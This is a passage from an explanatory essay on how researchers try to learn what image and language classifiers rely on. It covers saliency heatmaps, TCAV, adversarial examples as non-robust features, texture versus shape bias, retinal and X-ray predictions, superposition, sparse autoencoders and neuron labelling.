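| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. All four methods highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network used it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the normal network were even closer to the ideal map for the defective network. A bright tag on a heatmap therefore gives an engineer good reason to remove the tag and run the network again, but not yet to conclude that the network uses it.

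The researchers also simulated an engineer who does not know about the tag and has only images without it. They compared the two networks' heatmaps for such images and concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer, although the similarity scores support this less clearly. For hands, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, but they could not highlight a tag that was not in the image, and the engineer would normally have no defect-free network for comparison.

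*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It presents a way to compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown, and claims that some may be effective. But detecting that two networks' explanations differ is easier than naming the property that causes the difference, and only a named property can serve as a criterion.

The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed that a network depended on it, even when the researchers knew about the blur and used blurred images. A map can highlight the background, but it will look much the same whether the network responds to blur, colour or the objects there.

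### Scores for concepts

Concept-based methods address this problem by scoring properties instead of locations. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user collects pictures with stripes and random pictures without them. TCAV runs the network on all of them and finds the direction in a hidden layer that best separates the two sets. For each picture of a zebra, it then calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the output for "zebra". The score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

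In the toy networks, TCAV can show that the match between colour and shape matters and colour alone does not, which none of the scores for single inputs could do. Suppose the concept is "colour and shape match". In network A, the hidden values (A1, A2) are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two matching blocks and (0, 0) for the others, so the direction towards matching is (1, 1). A step in this direction raises the output, so the score is 100 percent. In network B, the direction is (−1, −1) and the score is also 100 percent. For the concept "red", the direction is (1, −1) in both networks, and a step in this direction does not change the output.

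However, someone had to propose the concept of a match. Its score is the same in both networks, although the rule "colour and shape match" does not hold for purple blocks in network A. A high score is evidence that a concept plays a part in the examples used, but people still need to test the exact rule on new cases.

In the experiments with planted signals, TCAV detected a network's dependence on the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues included them among the concepts. It also gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, because it found no dependence on these signals in normal networks. When the researchers tested only other concepts, such as medically relevant ones, they could not distinguish a defective network's scores from a normal one's. TCAV also failed to detect the blur even when it was a named concept, so naming a property is not always enough to detect a network's dependence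 on it. Perhaps the network does not represent blur along a single direction in the layer that TCAV examines, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Concept relevance propagation does not need a list of concepts from the user. It repeats the backward pass of LRP but follows only the relevance that flows through one chosen neuron or filter. This gives a separate heatmap for each neuron or filter. It also collects the images for which the chosen one contributed most, so that a person can name the property they share. This works well for network A and the red cylinder, because all the relevance flows through A1 and the images for A1 would all show red cylinders.

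The same procedure finds nothing in network B. Both hidden neurons are at 0, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias in the last layer. The red cylinder is in the class because it is not one of the exceptions, and no active neuron represents this. Discovering the rule would require looking at red boxes and blue cylinders, which activate B1 and B2 and lower the output.

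## Experiments and medical cases on what information classifiers use

The source tag in the horse pictures was easy to describe, but other classifiers use patterns that people cannot see even when they look for them. Some medical networks predict facts about patients that specialists cannot determine from the same images.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Since about 2013, researchers have known that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They call the altered image an adversarial example. A person may still see a dog, for example, while the network reports a frog. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these errors, which many researchers had treated as faults in the networks, often come from patterns that really do separate the classes but that people do not notice.

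A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose images of 100 by 100 pixels belong to two classes. The average brightness of a pixel is 0.51 in class A and 0.49 in class B, and random noise typically moves each pixel up or down by 0.1. To a person, both classes look like the same grey noise. But a computer can average all 10,000 pixels, which nearly cancels out the noise. This average is typically within 0.001 of the class's true value, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. Darkening every pixel of a class A image by 0.02 gives it the average of a class B image, and nobody would see the difference.

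Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Here f could be the average brightness minus 0.5. Let y be 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

average of [minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

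In the example, the average of y × f(x) is 0.01, so the feature is useful. It is not robust, because the average falls to −0.01 if an attacker can change each pixel by 0.02. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers built training sets whose labels look wrong. They started with a network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a target class, adjusted the pixels slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class, and saved the result with the target class as its label. In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, every picture of a given class got the same target, so every dog might be labelled "frog". They then trained new networks from scratch on these pictures and tested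 them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a selection from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Correct on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adjusted pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adjusted pictures, same switch for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

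Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. With the fixed switch, a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would do worse than that, because it would label an ordinary dog a frog. The new networks could do well only if the small adjustments contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

The researchers also tried to remove the invisible patterns. They took a network that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool by training it on altered images. They then rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that this network used. New networks trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures also became harder to fool. This result has held up less well than the one with wrong labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples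 Are Not Created Equal*. Training on wrong labels worked again, but networks trained on the rebuilt pictures got only 2.0 percent right when an attacker could change each pixel by about 3 percent of the brightness range, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training.

Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as networks rely on features that are not robust, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This conclusion is too general, because a pattern that people cannot see can still have a simple description. Anyone can understand the criterion "the average brightness is above 0.5" and check it with a computer, although nobody can see whether it holds. Photographs are harder because we do not have the formula in advance. Gabriel Goh made a start by drawing some useful but fragile features of linear models, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues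 (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, welcomed as progress towards showing what such features look like. Ilyas and colleagues also warn, rightly, that methods which make explanations look more natural may hide predictive features.

### Other explanations of the wrong-label experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh also tested whether the adjusted pictures contained some visible information. He trained a linear model on them, using only features he had proved to be robust. With random targets, the model classified 23.5 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so visible features explain part of that result. With the fixed switch, it classified 6.8 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers' fixed-switch result, though the lower of the two in their table, is therefore better evidence that classifiers use invisible patterns.

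Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mistakes classified 49.7 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Wallace argues that the wrong labels contain information about the first network, which the second can recover. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but say that this information is a set of features. For example, the first network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labelled a horse on grass as a frog. The second network then learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it to recognise real frogs. Anyone can see a green background, so proving that a pattern is invisible requires the fixed switch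 as well as success with wrong labels.

Some adversarial examples seem to be mere bugs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for changes that would fool one network but none of ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled another newly trained network in 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 52.1 percent for the usual adversarial changes. When he repeated the experiment with the fixed switch, networks trained on the usual adversarial examples classified 23.7 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 2.5 percent for networks trained on his. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

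Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures slightly, as they had done with the training pictures. The usual kind kept its false label in 95 percent of cases, while 86 percent of those that fooled only one network went back to the correct label. They also found that very small changes often exploit bugs and larger ones mostly exploit predictive features. A person who wants a criterion for a network would therefore treat bugs and predictive features differently, because several networks share the predictive features, which would make them worth describing, while bugs resemble a long list of exceptions specific to one network.

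Researchers disagree about whether these patterns should be called features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested them with methods that learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in missing patches or removing noise. On CIFAR-10, robust features preserved at least 79 percent of the accuracy that each method achieved on ordinary pictures, while fragile features preserved only 31 percent with the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to learning from labels. This is a good reason to doubt that they are part of what makes something a frog, but they are no less relevant to explaining a classifier that learned from labels, because shortcuts still affect its outputs.

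A different explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), an attacker can raise many unrelated features a little, and their overlaps with a target feature add up. If 100 features each rise by 0.05 and overlap with the target by 0.1, the target appears to rise by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The change to the picture then looks like noise, although each feature might have an ordinary meaning.

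Gorton and Lewis trained small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. More superposition usually made these networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a network trained on photographs, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it directly, so they could not test whether it caused that network's errors. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. If that is right, people who want readable networks could train them to ignore patterns that humans can't see, but the networks would lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

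### Texture, shape and a criterion that lasted six years

People can also be wrong about what a network uses when the patterns are visible. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a criterion in ordinary words, that convolutional networks (those that slide small filters across an image) trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, while people classify by shape. They tested this with pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer was one of the two classes, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it about 22 percent of the time.

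The claim was general, easy to understand and testable, and many later studies built on it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test could not support it. The "texture" in the combined pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture class. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. Most importantly, a network that follows one cue when two conflict may still depend on the other in normal pictures.

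Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories and tested twenty people on the same pictures. They disturbed overall shape by cutting each picture into 9 squares and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 squares. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey.

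| Share of normal accuracy that remains | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

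Shuffling 36 squares hurt ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing the surfaces did, whereas smoothing should have hurt it most if the network relied mainly on texture. The two ResNet-50 rows also show that networks with the same design can depend on local shape to very different degrees, so a criterion for "convolutional networks" as a group is probably too general.

The new test also has weaknesses. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 squares leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so the table compares a mild treatment with a severe one. Shuffling also creates false edges, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. But they report similar patterns with other filters, and when they suppressed two properties at once, networks did best if only shape was left. The results are good evidence against the old criterion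 but weaker evidence that "local shape" is the right replacement, because the short edges in a patch of fur, for example, could count as either texture or local shape, depending on the definition.

Which cues a classifier uses also depends on the task. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it relied more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture. The earlier claim that ResNet-50 favours texture over shape still predicts how it classifies an image of a cat with elephant skin, but the claim was wrong about ordinary photographs, in which the two cues rarely conflict.

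### Sex from photographs of the retina

People already had words for texture and shape, but networks can also use information that experts did not know an image contained. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from more than 280,000 patients. The networks could estimate several facts about a patient, including sex, which eye doctors had not known a photograph of the retina shows. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a study of people on the Japanese island of Kumejima, reviews these results and gives an average error of 3.26 years for age and an AUC of 0.97 for sex.

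AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well scores separate two groups. An AUC of 0.97 means that if we pick one man and one woman at random, the network ranks them correctly 97 percent of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. Later papers sometimes wrongly describe the 0.97 as the share of all patients that the network labels correctly.

Heatmaps suggested which parts of the retina mattered. According to *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model*, Poplin's networks mainly focused on blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, when they predicted risk factors for heart disease. The heatmaps did not reveal which properties of the retina mattered for predicting sex, because a highlighted vessel could matter for its width, colour, course or number of branches.

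In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet reproduced the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained a network with software that requires no programming, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, they used 175,825 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. The network classified 86.5 percent of patients correctly, but only 78.6 percent in data from elsewhere. Munk and colleagues got an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

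Korot's network performed worse on outside data, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to its source of photographs. Most of its ability carried over, however, so the retina probably does contain information about sex. Studies disagree about where that information is. Korot's study found that the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, was the region that mattered, whereas Munk and colleagues pointed to the optic disc. Both findings could be right, because the information may be in several places and different networks may use different parts of it.

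*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, another paper from Kumejima, still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive. The Kumejima researchers took a more direct approach and combined measurable properties of the photographs into a "fundus sex index" (the fundus is the back of the eye). Such an index is a criterion that people can read, but it describes a difference between men and women, and a network with the same accuracy could use different information.

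### From a network to signs that people can learn

Parsa Delavari and colleagues showed in 2023 how a network can help people find new criteria. They trained a network to recognise sex in photographs of the retina, then used pictures highlighting what seemed to influence its classifications to form 14 hypotheses about differences between male and female eyes. Nine of the hypothesised differences were significant in new photographs, and five of those nine were confirmed in another set. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

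The second test matters because checking 14 hypotheses at the usual 5 percent threshold gives a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false success. The five signs had to pass both tests. The pictures only suggested what to look for, as with the source tag.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance at telling male from female eyes, and no better than people without any medical knowledge. Afterwards they did much better. Words that eye doctors already had could therefore partly describe information that looked inaccessible in 2018, and people could apply the description to new cases. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a related approach to investigate whether an eye disease caused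 by diabetes looks different in men and women. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women matched in age, ethnicity and severity of the disease. Otherwise, a network could have used a difference in age, for example, to tell men from women.

It is still not known whether the network uses these signs. Men's vessels could be longer on average without the network using their length. To test this, one could edit photographs to lengthen only the vessels and see whether the network's output moves towards "male". One could also build a simple model from the five signs and compare its output with the network's for each patient. If the two made the same mistakes, the signs would probably account for most of what the network does. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the five signs leave out something the network uses.

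### Race from X-rays

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images in which doctors cannot recognise it. For X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and the networks also worked on images from other hospitals. A network meant to detect disease could therefore pick up race without anyone noticing and treat groups differently.

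The researchers tested whether the network relied on something people could check, such as body weight or diseases that are more common in one group. But body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, the distribution of diseases with only 0.61, and breast density in mammograms also with only 0.61. The researchers then filtered the images, either keeping broad areas of light and dark and removing fine detail, or the reverse. Networks could still predict race when the remaining fine detail no longer looked like an X-ray to a radiologist. The researchers also covered parts of the images or used only parts of them, and found no single region that accounted for the result.

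Tests that cover or filter an image show where the information survives, but information that survives almost everywhere can still have a simple description. In the example of the grey images with different average brightness, covering half of an image would leave 5,000 pixels, enough to separate the classes almost perfectly. Even a square of 10 by 10 pixels would give the right answer about 84 percent of the time. A search for the decisive region would fail, although the criterion fits in one sentence. Average brightness itself can't be the whole explanation for the X-rays, because filters that keep only fine detail remove it.

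In a later study of two popular collections of chest X-rays, William Lotter (2024) showed that how hospitals take and process the images influences networks that predict race. Some differences between the groups in these collections therefore come from equipment and settings rather than from the patients' bodies, much as the source tag came from the people who supplied the horse pictures. Lotter expects that many factors contribute, so the settings are unlikely to explain everything. But unlike the earlier experiments, his study identified a specific property that others can change and test.

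### Properties for which nobody has a concept

A network trained on a large and poorly understood dataset might succeed because it tracks a real property that also holds in new data but that scientists have no concept for. The network could not produce a description of it either. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in contrast to the horse Clever Hans, which gave the right answers for the wrong reasons.

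Boge's argument does not require networks to have concepts. People can combine a concept with many others and revise it. In Boge's example of similar flexibility, a dog treats another dog as a hunting partner on one occasion and as a threat on another, which suggests that it represents the other dog separately from these roles. He doubts that current networks have this flexibility and thinks they have "functional concept proxies" instead, which are things inside a network that function like a concept in some tasks and fail in others. A proxy for "dog" might be enough to sort photographs without being connected to the fact that dogs have legs. The problem arises in tasks, if there are any, where a network succeeds through its proxies and people fail with all the concepts they have.

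Boge regards adversarial examples as a reason to question whether a network's internal patterns are meaningful. The wrong-label experiment complicates this view. If a tiny change fools a network by adding a pattern that really is more common in pictures of frogs, the error shows that the network uses different information from people, but that information is still related to frogs. This case may even be an example of Boge's problem. Li and colleagues would object that a pattern that helps with one way of learning but little with others is too narrow to be scientifically real.

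One of Boge's examples of success without understanding is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shape of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it was as accurate as laboratory measurements in about two thirds of cases. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, a game in which players fold proteins, who remarked that such a system improves prediction without directly increasing our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. A network can therefore be useful without explaining this relationship. However, the network might use a long combination of many known properties, so the example doesn't show that it tracks a property nobody has a concept for.

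To argue that a network uses an unknown property, researchers would first have to show that it still succeeds on data from other places and other equipment. This would rule out most source tags and scanner settings. They would then have to show that no combination of known properties can reproduce the network's outputs. They can never show this conclusively, because someone may find a better combination. For example, predicting sex from retinal images looked like a good candidate for Boge's problem from 2018 until Delavari's study, which found that ordinary measurements of blood vessels explain at least some of the difference between the sexes.

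The most convincing evidence would therefore come after people had formed the missing concept. They could define a new quantity, measure it without the network, and check that changing it changes the network's output. If the quantity also predicted something the network had never been trained on, such as a disease, it would be hard to dismiss as a shortcut. The Kumejima researchers do something similar with known properties when they examine whether their index is related to body height, eyeball length or high blood pressure. Chess players who learn ideas from a game-playing network can also test those ideas in their own games.

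## Attempts to give single neurons and features a meaning

People can state a network's criterion in concepts only if they know which concepts its hidden layers contain. The obvious place to look is in single neurons. This worked for network A, where labels for two neurons explained how it sorts the four blocks.

A label for a neuron in a large network should let people predict when the neuron fires, meaning when its output is well away from zero, and what this changes in later layers. Researchers usually find labels by looking at the inputs that make a neuron fire most strongly. A label can fit all of these inputs and still lead to wrong predictions about when the neuron fires on other inputs and how it affects later layers.

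### A neuron for cats and cars

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described the neurons of InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014 that recognises objects in photographs. Many neurons seemed to have simple meanings, such as curves or dog heads. But neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic, because they respond to several kinds of input that people see as unrelated.

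The label "cat or car" is not enough to explain how later neurons use the output of 4e:55. Suppose one of them detects pets and has a positive weight for 4e:55. A photograph of a car would then also raise its output, unless other neurons lower it. We would understand this connection only after finding those other neurons, and they may have several meanings too. If ten neurons with two meanings each fire together, there are 1,024 possible combinations of meanings.

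The label also doesn't help us predict new cases. If the network grouped cats and cars for no reason, we can only find out whether it included teapots too by testing it on teapots.

### Five features in two neurons

Researchers have usually explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the overlapping of features, which Gorton and Lewis also use to explain adversarial examples. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. Superposition is a hypothesis about how the network stores features, used to explain the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

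Two neurons are enough for an example. We can draw their outputs as a point in a plane, with one neuron on each axis, and give five features arrows of length 1 that are 72 degrees apart. (These neurons can have negative outputs.)

| Feature present | Direction | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| F2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| F3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
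| F4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| F5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds to all five features and neuron 2 to four of them, so both look polysemantic, although each feature has its own direction. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two outputs by the feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. If only F1 is present, the check for F1 gives 1, the checks for its neighbours, F2 and F5, give cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 to each result and applying a ReLU leaves only the signal for F1.

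This can go wrong when two features are present together. If they are F1 and F3, the check for each gives only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the check for F2, which lies between them, gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The later layer then detects F2, which is absent, and misses F1 and F3. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which "dog" and "heart", when a network represents both at the same time, might be confused with "apple".

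Whether superposition helps therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each of the five features is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present in about 0.1 percent of inputs. If the network instead reserved each neuron for one feature and ignored the other three, it would miss a feature in about 3 percent of inputs. But if each feature were present half the time, two or more would be present in 81 percent of inputs, and the confusion would probably outweigh the benefit of representing the extra features.

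In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial features. The networks stored only two features when the features were common, but stored five, arranged in a pentagon, when they were rare. Large networks have much more room. In 7,168 dimensions, the width of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01.

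If superposition explains why neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, the two share the neuron only because they rarely appear in the same place, and there is no common meaning to find.

### Sparse autoencoders

On this view the meaningful elements are directions rather than neurons, and someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list x of neuron outputs, it computes

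f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + d

The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, often many times more than x has neurons, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of the table D is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and d to lower

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of all entries of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is smaller when the autoencoder uses fewer features, and λ sets its weight.

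In the pentagon, when only F1 is present, the neurons output (1, 0). The autoencoder can reconstruct this exactly by setting F1 to 1, which adds λ to the loss, or by setting F2 and F5 to 1.62 each, which adds 3.24λ, so the correct description has the lower penalty. But when F1 and F3 are present together, the neurons output (0.19, 0.59), and setting F2 to 0.62 reconstructs this exactly. This adds only 0.62λ, compared with 2λ for the correct description. The method therefore finds the right features only if such coincidences are rare, which is more plausible in thousands of dimensions than in two.

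In 2023, Anthropic tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata recalls in the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Many of the features the autoencoder found were much clearer, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

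A year later, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and on pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. This is evidence of how the feature affects later layers, which no collection of examples could provide. However, the feature never reaches such a high value without intervention.

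### Features that depend on the dictionary

Some features split into more specific ones when researchers make the dictionary larger. In the small model, one feature fired for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it was replaced by three: one mainly for digits, one mainly for letters, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This need not be a mistake, since people also use both general and specific words, such as "dog" and "poodle". But the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size, which the researchers chose.

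Absorption is a bigger problem for labels. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". If both are used to describe "short", both add to the penalty. Training can avoid this by changing the direction of the "short" feature so that it includes the information about the first letter. The general feature then fires for "snow" and "sugar" but not for "short". David Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in 2024. A person who looks only at the strongest examples sees only words that start with S, so they cannot notice the exceptions.

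Autoencoders also leave part of the activity unexplained. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When the researchers gave GPT-4's later layers the autoencoder's reconstruction of this activity instead of the original, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Labeling all 16 million features would therefore still leave out some activity that affects the output.

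*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2025 different teams had made different feature maps of the same model. Many features were also vaguer than their labels. For example, a feature labelled "God" might fire for any awe-inspiring text, or for text with no logical connection to God.

In 2025, researchers tested autoencoders the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps. They trained autoencoders on language models with random parameters and got scores for interpretability and reconstruction that were often close to those for trained models. One possible explanation they give is that text contains many rare, overlapping features, which random layers largely preserve. For instance, a random layer gives similar outputs whenever it receives the same word, so "fires for this word" can be a true label in a network that has learned nothing.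 Some features in trained models clearly do come from learning, but the usual average scores are not enough to tell which ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders in the same year. The team tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, including kinds of requests not in the training examples. A linear probe, a single weighted sum of the model's internal numbers fitted to labelled examples, did better than detectors built from autoencoder features. The team then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a similar result from AxBench, a set of tests for finding concepts in language models and steering the models with them, where sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple methods. Shafran, Geiger and Geva add in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*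 that the features often do poorly in causal tests, which check whether changing a feature changes the output in the way one would expect from its label.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to dictionaries, which might reveal something nobody thought to look for. A probe, like TCAV, needs examples of what to look for. But a dictionary's labels have to be right for it to reveal anything new, and absorption and vague features are reasons to doubt them.

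### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can label millions of neurons or features by hand. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read short texts together with a neuron's output for each word and wrote a description of what made the neuron fire. Using only this description, GPT-4 then estimated the neuron's output for each word in new texts. The researchers scored the description by how well these estimates matched the real outputs.

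This procedure treats a label as a criterion, since a wrong label leads to wrong estimates. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in output for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent. The post concludes that every serious attempt to interpret the neurons of realistic image or text models has found polysemantic neurons.

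Newer methods allow a neuron to have several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to divide the texts for which a neuron's output is high into groups that each express a different concept, and to describe each group separately. This can replace one vague label with several precise ones, but they are all still based on texts with high outputs.

A neuron's lower outputs may mean something different from its highest ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that neurons that stood out for one concept also responded to others, and that the output ranges for different concepts usually overlapped little. For example, a neuron might output around 5 for football and around 2 for rain. Its strongest examples would all be about football, so someone who labeled it from those examples would miss its response to rain. If later layers respond differently to 2 and 5, both meanings affect what they compute.

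### Cammarata's V shape

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the start-up Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence from InceptionV1, and that people can study neurons without untangling them first. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is the neuron 4e:55. In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes how he went back to the pictures of cats and cars, wondered for a few seconds what single thing they might show, and saw a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the front of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not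 be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The new label is better than "cat or car" because it predicts that the neuron responds to the pool table. It also explains how the imagined pet neuron could work, by combining a V shape from 4e:55 with fur from another neuron. Earlier accounts claimed that there was no such common property. For example, *what are polysemantic neurons* says that researchers had looked for a unifying concept like sleekness in neurons of this kind and found that the neurons responded only to cats and cars. The pool table contradicts this if it makes the neuron fire about as strongly as a cat does.

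But it is easy to find something that cats and cars have in common. Both have two bright, round things at the front, so the label "a pair of eyes or headlights" would have looked just as convincing in the original pictures. Choosing between the two labels requires new pictures. If the neuron detects pairs of eyes, it should fire for an owl but not for a pool table. Testing whether a V is enough would require pictures of plain Vs, such as letters and folded paper, and of cats whose faces do not form a V.

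Cammarata seems to have weakened his claim about neuron 4e:55. In the passage that thezvi quotes, he says it is a V-shape neuron and not a cat and car neuron. HeadTopics reports that a revision of 30 October says the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If the neuron responds much more to V-shaped cats and cars than to other Vs, the V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron but is not by itself a criterion for when the neuron fires.

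Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that he and Olah found in 2019. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across several neurons that detect dogs, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses this combination and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this one seemed to have.

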